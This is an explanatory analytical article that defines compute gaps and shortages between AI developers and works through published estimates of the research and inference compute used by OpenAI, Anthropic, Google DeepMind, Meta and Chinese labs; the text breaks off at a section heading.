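# Compute deficits between AI developers: what the term means and how to measure one

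## What does it mean to say that an AI developer has a compute deficit?

Compute is the computing power that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence models. It comes from specialised chips, which the largest developers own or rent by the hundreds of thousands, and analysts and investors often rank developers by how much of it they have. In a memo to investors on April 8, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put its own capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and estimated that Anthropic, the rival that makes the Claude models, had 1.4 gigawatts. A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power, and the figures most likely refer to the peak draw of the computing equipment. Ghaffary's *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* equates one gigawatt with the needs of roughly 750,000 American homes.

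OpenAI argued in the memo, which had the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", that a developer with too little capacity will eventually struggle both to improve its products and to serve its customers (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). It wrote that the gap matters because "compute is now a product constraint". In a passage quoted by Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, OpenAI also claimed that each new generation of infrastructure lets it train more capable models, while better hardware and algorithms make every answer cheaper to produce. It expected its lead to widen through 2027.

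OpenAI had good reasons to want investors to believe this. It planned to spend about $600 billion on data centers and chips by 2030, which critics had called too costly, and it had just raised $122 billion to help pay for it. Quartz noted that both companies were moving toward a stock market listing and that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in American companies' spending on AI. The memo also came right after Anthropic announced a stronger model, Mythos, that only selected partners could use. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* recounts that Anthropic gave safety as the reason for limiting access, but OpenAI pointed investors to the analyst Ben Thompson, who had suggested that a lack of compute might have played a part.

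OpenAI's figures may be right despite its self-interest, but its 1.9 gigawatts for its own fleet deserves more trust than its 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic's. OpenAI knows its own fleet, and the research group Epoch AI got nearly the same size when it estimated that fleet from OpenAI's reported cloud bill, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI calls the Anthropic figure a "potentially-biased estimate" by a competitor and allows for a true value anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. A competitor's bias would probably push the estimate down, but the spending data suggest it is too high. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, about 42 percent of what OpenAI paid, whereas 1.4 gigawatts is about 74 percent of 1.9. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips. In either case, Epoch AI's *Introducing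 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes Anthropic as "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI in 2025.

Anthropic replied by referring reporters to a statement by its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao. Rao had made the statement two days before OpenAI sent the memo, although Tangermann described the reply as striking back. In the statement, Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for several gigawatts of new capacity from 2027. Rao called the deal part of a "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure" and said it was the company's largest compute commitment so far, made to keep pace with its growth. The statement contains no figure for Anthropic's capacity in 2025, so the reply did not settle whether the figures were right.

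Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much risk to take when buying compute. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that losing customers for a while is better than bankrupting the company by overestimating demand. He had also said that some competitors took too much risk. OpenAI answered in the memo that Anthropic's caution now looked "less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive". Kim sided with OpenAI, partly because Claude so often went down when he tried to use it. But comparing 1.4 with 1.9 gigawatts cannot settle whether Anthropic has enough compute for its customers, because it could have had less than OpenAI and still had enough.

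### Chips, operations, training and inference

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers called weights. Running a network is mostly multiplication and addition. The computer multiplies the input by the weights, adds up the products, and passes the results to the next layer of weights. An ordinary processor can do this, but slowly. AI chips are faster because they do enormous numbers of these operations at the same time. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium.

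One multiplication or addition of this sort is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP count is an amount of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a rate. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many analysts use as a yardstick, has a peak rate of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s when it works with low-precision 8-bit numbers. Ten thousand H100s running at that peak for thirty days would do about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A fleet of chips has a rate and a finished training job has an amount, and confusing the two leads to mistakes because a developer with a small fleet can match a rival's training job by running for longer.

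Training produces the model. The developer feeds it huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts its weights step by step to improve its predictions. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question.

Running a model and training it rely on the same arithmetic. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each weight in use requires one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 100 billion weights in use needs about 200 billion operations per token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) also adds operations that increase with the length of the text. Dividing the H100's peak rate by 200 billion gives a ceiling of just under 10,000 tokens per second.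 Real systems stay well below such ceilings. When Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 test runs on Nvidia hardware, the chips reached about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed, and delays in moving data slowed them further. Training on a token takes the same forward calculation plus a backward one that works out how each weight should change, which brings the total to roughly three times as many operations.

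Developers can therefore use much the same machines for training and inference. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between serving users and research and development. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing, told Scientific American that inference peaks while people are awake, whereas training runs continuously. He prefers to contrast research with serving, rather than training with inference, because much of the work on new models consists of trying out ideas. In the comparisons below, "training" includes these experiments. A chip cannot run an experiment while it is handling a customer's request.

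### A gap and a shortage

Neither the industry nor the research literature appears to have settled on a definition of "compute deficit". The European Commission's *AI Gigafactories*, which describes a plan for large European data centers, uses "deficit", "gap" and "shortage" for the same lack of computing infrastructure in three successive sentences. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, mostly compares the output of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei with Nvidia's, but also warns of a Chinese chip shortage because demand there is outrunning supply. Vendrell, in *AI Compute Is Running On Fumes*, uses "compute deficit" to mean demand in excess of supply, without comparing rivals. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads a Google product for software developers, used "gap" in that sense too when he guessed, in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI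 Studio lead*, that supply was falling further behind demand every day.

The closest thing to a dictionary entry is Envisioning's *Compute Gap* (2026), which covers only the difference in training compute between American and Chinese developers. An older phrase, "compute divide", appears in the subtitle of *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), which describes how companies gained ground in AI research, and universities outside the top hundred lost ground, as the research came to need more compute.

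Since usage gives no guidance, the terms need fixing. From here on "compute deficit" is only a loose umbrella. A compute gap means that one developer has less compute than another:

gap = 1 − A/B

where A is the compute of the smaller developer and B that of the larger, in the same unit, on the same date and under the same counting rules. The memo's figures give 1 − 1.4/1.9, a gap of about 26 percent. The base matters, because the same figures also mean that OpenAI had about 36 percent more than Anthropic. Power is a rough measure as well, since some chips do more work per watt than others, and for that reason analysts often convert fleets into an equivalent number of H100s.

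A compute shortage means that a developer has less compute than its own work and its customers would use:

shortage = demand at current prices − usable capacity

If the result is zero or negative, there is no shortage. "Usable" excludes chips that a developer has ordered or announced but cannot yet run, and accounts for the difference between rated and real speed. The definition specifies "at current prices" because demand depends on price. If a developer doubles its prices, some customers leave and the shortage shrinks, even though the developer has no more chips than before. The phrase is needed because, according to Heim, AI companies currently prefer to limit each customer's usage rather than raise prices, and those limits are a sign that customers want more at current prices than the company can supply.

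The wording is harder to apply to research, where nobody pays per token. Researchers can always think of another experiment, so their demand is unlimited unless compute has some price. Google's former research lab Google Brain once solved this with an internal market, in which staff received credits to buy time on chips at prices that moved with demand, according to two of its former researchers in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026). Most developers have no such explicit system. A workable reading is that research demand consists of the projects a developer would run if it could get more chips at the market rental rate. That rate changes, so a claim about a shortage needs a date, as a claim about a gap does. A one-year contract for H100s cost 60 percent more per hour in the autumn of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Hindustan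 Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

### Six claims

Either meaning can apply to training, to inference, or to a developer's total compute. That makes six separate claims, illustrated here with two imaginary developers, A and B.

| Scope | Gap | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A has 30 percent less compute than B for developing new models. | A's researchers have worthwhile experiments waiting because no chips are free. |
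| Inference | A runs its finished models on half as many chips as B. | A caps its subscribers' usage because it cannot answer every request they would make at today's prices. |
| Total | A's whole fleet is three quarters the size of B's. | A's research and its customers together would use more chips than A has. |

None of the six implies another. Suppose A has 60,000 usable chips and B has 100,000 of the same type, with demand and allocation as follows.

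| Chips | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable capacity | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Research demand | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Customer demand at current prices | 25,000 | 80,000 |
| Chips assigned to research | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| Chips assigned to customers | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| Total shortage | none | 30,000 |

A has a total gap of 40 percent, yet it has all the compute it wants and 5,000 idle chips. B, the larger developer, is 30,000 chips short, so B is the compute-constrained company even though A has the smaller fleet.

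Which developer has the gap also depends on whether inference or training is compared. In inference, A has a gap of about 67 percent, because it serves its customers with 25,000 chips and B uses 75,000. In training, B has a gap of about 17 percent, because it has given most of its chips to its customers and left its researchers with fewer than A's. B also has some choice about where its shortage falls. It is currently 5,000 chips short of meeting customer demand and 25,000 short of meeting research demand. If B moved another 5,000 chips to its customers, it could serve every request and remove its usage limits, but it would still be short 30,000 chips, all of them in research, where the public cannot see the shortage. Smooth service is therefore weak evidence that a developer has enough compute.

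A developer's shortage can change with its prices and growth. If B raised its prices until its customers wanted only 50,000 chips' worth of service, its shortage would disappear. If A became popular and its customer demand rose from 25,000 to 40,000 chips, A would be short by 10,000. The total gap would stay at 40 percent in both cases.

In its memo to investors, OpenAI moved between these claims. The comparison of 1.9 with 1.4 gigawatts describes a total gap, the remark about a product constraint concerns inference shortages, and the promise of more capable models concerns training. Showing that the gap left Anthropic with a shortage would require knowing how much compute its customers wanted, and the published passages of the memo don't include that figure. A second OpenAI memo, which its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, sent to staff the same month, made the shortage claim more directly.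 *OpenAI internal memo attacks Anthropic*, published by crypto.news, reports that she called Anthropic's compute position a "strategic misstep", and Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* adds that she tied it to throttled usage and unreliable service.

There was also evidence of a shortage from outside OpenAI. In late March 2026 some of Claude's heaviest users reported using up a five-hour allowance in twenty minutes, and Anthropic told subscribers that sessions would count faster against their limits at peak times. Anthropic's annualised revenue had also risen from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion in little over three months, far faster than anyone can build data centers. The usage limits and revenue growth make it very probable that Anthropic had a shortage in the spring of 2026 as well as a gap, while the gigawatt figures are evidence only of the gap.

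OpenAI, the larger of the two, was rationing in the same weeks. It dropped its video generator Sora, partly to free up compute, and put new daily limits on one of its subscription plans, Tech Brew reports. Google is an even clearer example of a developer that has a large fleet of chips and is still short of them. Epoch AI estimates that Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably led on compute in 2025 together with OpenAI, and Google has enough chips to rent some to Anthropic. But its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the company as "compute constrained" in the near term. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, told the Los Angeles Times that a large training run in 2024 had led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter. Google's researchers were competing for chips with its search engine and its cloud customers.

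In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, a Chinese researcher, Lin, said that meeting daily demand already took up the vast majority of his side's compute, while OpenAI and others were putting theirs into next-generation research. Lin did not say that customers went unserved, but serving them left little compute for long-term projects. Research therefore had less compute than his colleagues wanted and less than OpenAI had.

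## What counts as training compute and what counts as inference compute?

An analyst often can't tell training compute from inference compute by looking at the chips, because much of the work of making a model consists of running one, and developers also run their finished models for their own staff. How the analyst classifies these jobs greatly affects the estimate. Epoch AI's figures imply that training compute made up about 7 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 if the term covers only the final training runs behind released models, and about 74 percent if it covers all the work of developing them.

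Analysts can compare developers better by sorting compute by purpose, and counting everything that goes into making a model, than by counting only the jobs that adjust a model's weights. A chip that spends an hour generating text to train next year's model is unavailable to customers for that hour, even though it isn't adjusting any weights. "Research compute" therefore means the compute a developer uses to develop models, and "inference compute" means the compute it uses to run finished models, for customers or inside the company. "Training" alone is too vague for comparisons, so from here on it appears mainly in "final training run", the run that produces a released model.

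### Nine kinds of work

| Workload | Do the chips adjust weights? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Yes, though its last stages include a lot of running | Research compute |
| Experiments | Usually | Research compute |
| Unreleased models | Yes | Research compute |
| Synthetic data | No | Research compute |
| Reinforcement learning | For part of the time | Research compute |
| Evaluation | No | Research compute |
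| Staff use of the company's own agents | No | Inference compute |
| Free users | No | Inference compute |
| Paying users | No | Inference compute |

When most people hear that a company is training a model, they picture the final training run, which has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Compute is harder to count when developers reuse a base model. If a company pre-trains one base model and releases four versions of it in a year, each with fresh post-training, it is debatable whether each of the later three counts as a full run or only as its post-training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) counts the base once. That seems right, since otherwise the same chip-hours would be counted several times.

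Before the final run, researchers train small models to find out whether a change in the data or the design helps, then larger ones to see whether the gain holds at larger scale. They commit the big cluster only once they have some confidence. These experiments are clearly research, but the largest trial runs are harder to classify because they differ from a final run only in what the company does with the result.

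Unreleased models are the extreme case of this. Anthropic warned investors that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed" and that a run may last weeks or months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). If the model disappoints and the company shelves it, the compute counts as exploration, even though the chips did the same work as in a successful run. A run can therefore be classified as final only after the company decides whether to release the model. Partial releases are harder to classify. For example, whether Anthropic's limited offering of Mythos counts as a release depends on whether the definition requires public access. These classifications affect estimates of how large the final runs were, but not the split between research and inference, because all of these runs are research.

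Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. For example, a developer might have a strong model solve a million mathematics problems step by step and then train a smaller model on the solutions. Generating the solutions is inference, the same process as answering customers' questions, but it counts as research compute because the solutions are used to train a model.

Reinforcement learning fits the old division between training and inference worst, because it runs the model as part of training. The developer has the model write many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a piece of code that must pass a test. The program scores the attempts, an update shifts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as producing it, but producing it can take more chip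 time, because the model writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Suppose the chips reach 5 percent of their peak rate while the model writes and 30 percent during the update. If producing a token takes one unit of work, it occupies a chip for 1/0.05 = 20 units of time, and the update occupies it for 3/0.30 = 10. Running the model then takes two thirds of the chip time, and more if the developer discards some attempts without training on them.

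This also makes the total number of operations in a final run hard to interpret. Two developers can report the same total even though one used more reinforcement learning and so kept its chips busy for much longer.

Evaluation means running a model on tests to measure its skills or look for dangerous behaviour. Before release, developers use the results to make decisions about the model, so the compute is research compute. After release, the same tokens can be both a service and an experiment, as when a developer gives two versions of a model to two groups of customers and compares the results. Counting these tokens as inference is simplest, because the company would have had to answer those customers anyway.

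The hardest case, and probably a growing one, is staff use of the company's own agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). An agent that writes billing software is doing ordinary inference with an employee as the customer. An agent that writes the code for the next training run is doing research, though the chips run inference in both cases. One usable convention is to count the agent's own tokens as inference compute and any experiments it starts as research compute. This is arbitrary, and a company's accountants may well do it differently.

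Free users get the same model runs as paying users, or cheaper ones, so their use counts as inference. A company can record the cost of serving them as a cost of sales, or as marketing on the theory that some will later subscribe. An estimate of a developer's inference compute based on its cost of sales will miss any free use recorded as marketing. For OpenAI, which has around one billion users, that omission could be large.

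Some of the inference that developers run for paying customers helps train rival models. Denain and Wu recount Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, had drawn more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models on the answers. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks this group likely includes other AI developers doing the same. Producing these answers is inference compute for Anthropic, but the rival uses them as synthetic data, so its models have more compute behind them than a count of its own chips would suggest.

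### How much goes into the final run

In a study published with Epoch AI in March 2026, Denain and Wu set out to measure how much research compute goes into the runs that produce released models. Epoch AI had estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on such runs, but that estimate covered one company in one year. In January 2026 two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong, and their listing documents disclosed how much each had spent on compute for research and development. Both also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the compute used in their final runs.

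The calculation divides the cost of the final runs by the reported research compute spending. For the spending, Denain and Wu used the latest windows available, October 2024 to September 2025 for MiniMax ($141 million) and July 2024 to June 2025 for Z.ai ($216 million). They matched each window with models released one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's compute some months before the public sees it. Epoch AI's database supplied the number of operations in each training run. To turn operations into dollars they used this formula:

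cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak FLOP/s is the chip's rated speed, and utilization is the share of that speed the job achieves. Multiplying them gives the actual speed, and the 3,600 converts seconds to hours, so the division gives chip-hours. They assumed Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. They also assumed a utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

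The estimated cost of a run depends heavily on the assumed utilization and price. At 25 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. The cost is $5.6 million with the lowest utilization and highest price, and $1.2 million with the highest utilization and lowest price. To account for this, Denain and Wu drew the uncertain inputs at random 50,000 times and looked at the spread of results. In each draw they applied one utilization and one price to all models, reasoning that these mostly reflect market conditions. This is the cautious choice, because with separate draws for each model, high and low errors would have cancelled out and made the final estimate look more certain than it is.

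Final training runs made up 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The finding that they are a minority is fairly safe for OpenAI, where the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of five for final runs to reach half. MiniMax's figure is less certain because it depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02. Its developers disclosed too little for a precise estimate, and its final run may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent, but that is an underestimate because the total still includes the research spending behind Hailuo.

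Several smaller problems could move the numbers by some points, but none would make final runs the bulk of the spending. Z.ai's spending covers only compute bought from outside firms, not its own hardware, so its true share is probably a little lower than 12.3 percent. The article also gives two ranges for utilization in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. For the same number of operations, the appendix's range makes reinforcement learning two to five times as expensive. A separate Epoch AI comparison of company spending attaches almost the same MiniMax figure, $142 million, to the nine months from January to September 2025. If that period is correct, MiniMax spent more than $141 million over the full twelve months, and its share is lower too.

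Denain and Wu themselves raise a more important caveat, which is that their shares measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments perform fewer operations per dollar than final runs because they lose more hardware time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If experiments got half as many operations out of each dollar, the final runs' 9.6 percent share of OpenAI's spending would correspond to about 17.5 percent of operations. The correction shrinks as reinforcement learning takes up more of the final run, because reinforcement learning also has low utilization.

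Operations are the natural unit for comparing training runs, but spending is better suited to measuring a compute gap or shortage because it tracks the hours for which a chip was reserved. Those hours include idle time between experiments, when the chip performs no operations but doesn't serve customers either.

The study also tested the idea that a company behind the frontier can put a bigger share of its research compute into final runs, because it can learn from the leaders what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax's share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu rightly draw no conclusion from three companies.

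### Anthropic's filing as a test case

Anthropic, one of the largest developers, published official figures in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same period of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026).

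*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) breaks that bill down. Serving customers took $2.38 billion, or 27 percent, and free access took an estimated $0.64 billion at most, or 7 percent. The remainder, at least $5.93 billion or 66 percent, went to research and internal use.

The $5.93 billion is a residual, calculated by subtracting the two other items from the total. Because the figure for free access is an upper bound, the residual is a lower bound. If free access cost nothing, the residual would be $6.57 billion, or 73 percent of the bill. The range from 66 to 73 percent reflects only the uncertainty about free users. The residual includes final runs, failed runs, synthetic data, evaluation and reinforcement learning, but also Anthropic staff's own use of Claude. Staff use is inference compute under the definitions used here, so research compute proper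 must be smaller than the residual. Anthropic has not disclosed how much smaller.

The figure for serving customers is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource". The company rents one pool of chips for everything, so it has no separate bill for serving customers and has to decide how much of the shared bill to assign to them. It has not published its method for doing this.

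The method can make a large difference. Suppose a developer rents 100 chips. Its customers need 40 of them during the twelve busy hours of the day and 10 at night, and research runs on the rest. If accountants divide the bill by chip-hours used, serving takes 25 percent, because customers use an average of 25 chips over the day. But the developer could also argue that it had to rent 40 chips for its customers and that research only uses the spare ones at night, in which case serving takes 40 percent.

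Price is another complication. On November 2, Anthropic amended the filing to add its third-quarter results, which showed an operating loss. It attributed the loss largely to spending $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which the filing describes as costing "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) puts total compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter at $9.9 billion, more than in the previous six months combined. So about half of the quarter's compute spending went to short-term compute at the higher price.

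This matters for the split because spending is then no longer proportional to the number of chips. If a company uses 50 chips at $3 an hour for customers and 50 at $2 for research, its customers account for 60 percent of the spending but half of the chips. Charging every job the fleet's average price would remove the distortion, but outsiders don't know whether Anthropic does that. The same effect makes it harder to infer the fleet's growth from spending. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose by $14.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, an increase of 329 percent according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Some of that money was a premium for getting compute quickly. The company expects to use even more short-term compute soon, so its spending in late 2026 will be a poor guide to the size of its fleet.

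Anthropic's accounts may also classify too much spending as research. OnlyCFO (2026), a newsletter for finance staff, points out in *Anthropic's S-1* that Anthropic records the cost of developing its models as research and development rather than as a cost of sales. Software companies do the same, but their products sell for years, whereas models that Anthropic had released within the previous six months brought in more than 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue. If models become outdated that quickly, part of the research spending is a cost of staying in business. As a test, OnlyCFO moved half of the research spending, an arbitrary share, into the cost of sales, which gave a gross margin of about 55.5 percent for the first half of the year.

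That is a fair point about profits, but a bad reason to count any training chips as inference chips. An investor wants to know what it costs to keep earning today's revenue, but someone comparing developers' compute needs to know what the chips were used for. Chips in a training run were used to make a new model, even if the company had no commercial choice but to make it.

### Comparing the splits

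Anthropic's draft prospectus put its 2025 compute spending at $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Epoch AI's earlier figures add up to $6.8 billion. They were based on press reports that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training its models and had a gross margin of 40 percent on revenue of $4.5 billion. That margin implies a cost of sales of $2.7 billion, and Epoch AI assumed that all of it was inference compute.

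The $2.7 billion looks odd next to the 2026 figures. It implies that Anthropic spent 60 cents on serving per dollar of revenue in 2025, compared with about 15 cents in the first half of 2026 ($2.38 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion). Some of that drop is surely real, since total compute and infrastructure expense per dollar of revenue fell by 81 percent between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, as OnlyCFO notes. But the 2025 margin in the press reports may also have included costs, such as free users or payments to cloud partners, that Downing's figure for serving leaves out. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative" because nobody outside Anthropic knew which accounting rules lay behind them.

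OpenAI has no public filing to check against. Epoch AI uses reported cloud bills of $6.8 billion for 2024 and $16.3 billion for 2025. Research took about $5 billion of the 2024 bill, which is the source of the 74 percent figure. The final training runs took 9.6 percent of that research spending, or about 7 percent of the whole bill. Epoch AI estimates that research took roughly half of the 2025 bill, so its share fell by about a third in a year while the amount rose to around $8 billion.

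| Developer and period | Research | Inference and other | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | at least $5.9 billion, with internal use | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66%, with internal use |
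| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Anthropic may well favour research more than OpenAI does, but this table is weak evidence for it. The rows cover different periods and may not treat free users and staff in the same way. If Claude's work for Anthropic's staff took a tenth of the company's compute bill, counting it as inference would lower the minimum estimate of Anthropic's research share from 66 to 56 percent, closing most of the gap with OpenAI's half.

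The shares also don't indicate amounts. Z.ai put 95 percent of its compute spending into research in the first half of 2025, mainly because it had few customers to serve. That came to $183 million, less than a tenth of what Anthropic paid for compute and infrastructure in the same six months.

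## Whose compute is it: owned, rented, allocated or promised?

Analysts often disagree about which chips a developer has, and they need to settle this before splitting its compute between research and inference. At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents (usually abbreviated H100e and matched on peak 8-bit speed) and Meta about 2.3 million, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none. A ranking by ownership would put OpenAI near the bottom, although probably only Google DeepMind could match the compute OpenAI was using.

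### Ownership and use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip under the cloud company that owns it, while Epoch's separate work on chip users counts it under the developer that rents it. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Among the large independent developers, only Elon Musk's xAI owned most of its chips. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026, and xAI is now called SpaceXAI.

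Use is a better basis than ownership for comparing developers. While Anthropic rents a chip from Google, the chip can train Claude but not Google's Gemini models. Counting Google's chips by ownership and Anthropic's by use would also count that chip twice. A chip counts as used here if the developer can run work on it, even if it sits idle, because Epoch AI doesn't estimate idle time.

Ownership is also getting harder to define. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, the company will lease chips itself and place them in data centers that partners build and run for it. How accountants classify those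 chips won't change how many models Anthropic can train on them.

Who owns the chips affects how secure a developer's supply is. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell their own AI models, and Anthropic warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

### How much of Google's fleet goes to DeepMind?

For a lab inside a larger company, the analyst has to estimate how much of the parent's fleet the lab can use. Google has disclosed one useful number. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. But Google Cloud serves Gemini to business customers as well as renting out chips, so part of its half supports DeepMind's models. The other half also runs search, advertising, translation and self-driving cars. Epoch AI therefore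 estimates DeepMind's share of the fleet in two parts:

DeepMind's share = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Here c is Google Cloud's share of the compute (central value 50 percent), a is the share of cloud compute that runs DeepMind's models (35 percent), and b is the share of internal compute that goes to DeepMind's research and consumer products (57 percent). These central values give a result of 46 percent, and Epoch AI's range is 32 to 67 percent.

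The value for *a* comes from a comparison with Anthropic, which probably sells more AI to businesses than Google does and likely ran all its inference on less than 1 million H100e. Google Cloud had perhaps 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, so business use of Gemini probably took less than half of the cloud fleet.

The evidence for b is weaker. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a cost item that consists mainly of shared AI research, nearly as much as the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development. The item also covers salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, so it supports a large DeepMind share but doesn't show how large. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, put DeepMind's research and training alone at roughly 40 percent of all Google's compute. If Google Cloud takes half of the total, DeepMind's research and training would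 use 80 percent of the internal half, leaving 20 percent for the Gemini chatbot, search, advertising and everything else. SemiAnalysis's estimate may be too high, or Google may have measured its half differently, since it hasn't said whether the split refers to power, money or operations.

Whether DeepMind had more or less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025 depends on its share of Google's fleet. About 3.4 million H100e of that fleet were probably running, so DeepMind had about 1.1 million if its share was 32 percent and 2.3 million if it was 67 percent. OpenAI probably had about 1.7 million, which is more than DeepMind's lower figure and less than its higher one.

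### How much of Meta's fleet goes to its AI lab?

Meta's AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, shares the company's chips with recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. These are also large neural networks, and they support an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason to give them a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the lab gets between 33 and 80 percent of Meta's compute, with about half as the central value, but calls the estimate "vibe-sy".

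Early in 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than to generative AI. The lab could still have received more than half of the AI spending, because much of the core-business spending need not be on AI. Suppose 70 percent of capital spending went to AI and 51 percent went to the core business. The 30 percent not spent on AI all belongs to the core business, which leaves 21 percent for recommenders. Recommenders would then have 30 percent of the AI spending, and the lab would have the other 70 percent.

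Other evidence suggests that the lab's share was near the middle of the range. Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that recommenders used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's chips, and SemiAnalysis attributes to the lab about half of the compute that Meta added that year. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute" while recruiting for it. That promise is a reason to expect the lab's share to rise, but it is poor evidence of how many chips the lab had by December.

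Meta also rents compute. In 2025 it reportedly signed contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius that will cost about $7 billion to $8 billion a year once they are fully running, but little of that capacity was available by the end of the year. CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 show only two customers above 10 percent of its revenue, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore below 10 percent and paying CoreWeave at most about $800 million a year, roughly a third of the full rate for its CoreWeave contract. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had only about 90,000 H100e of rented compute at the end of 2025. At the prices Epoch assumes, all the contracts at full rate would buy 600,000 H100e or more.

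### Models that cloud companies run

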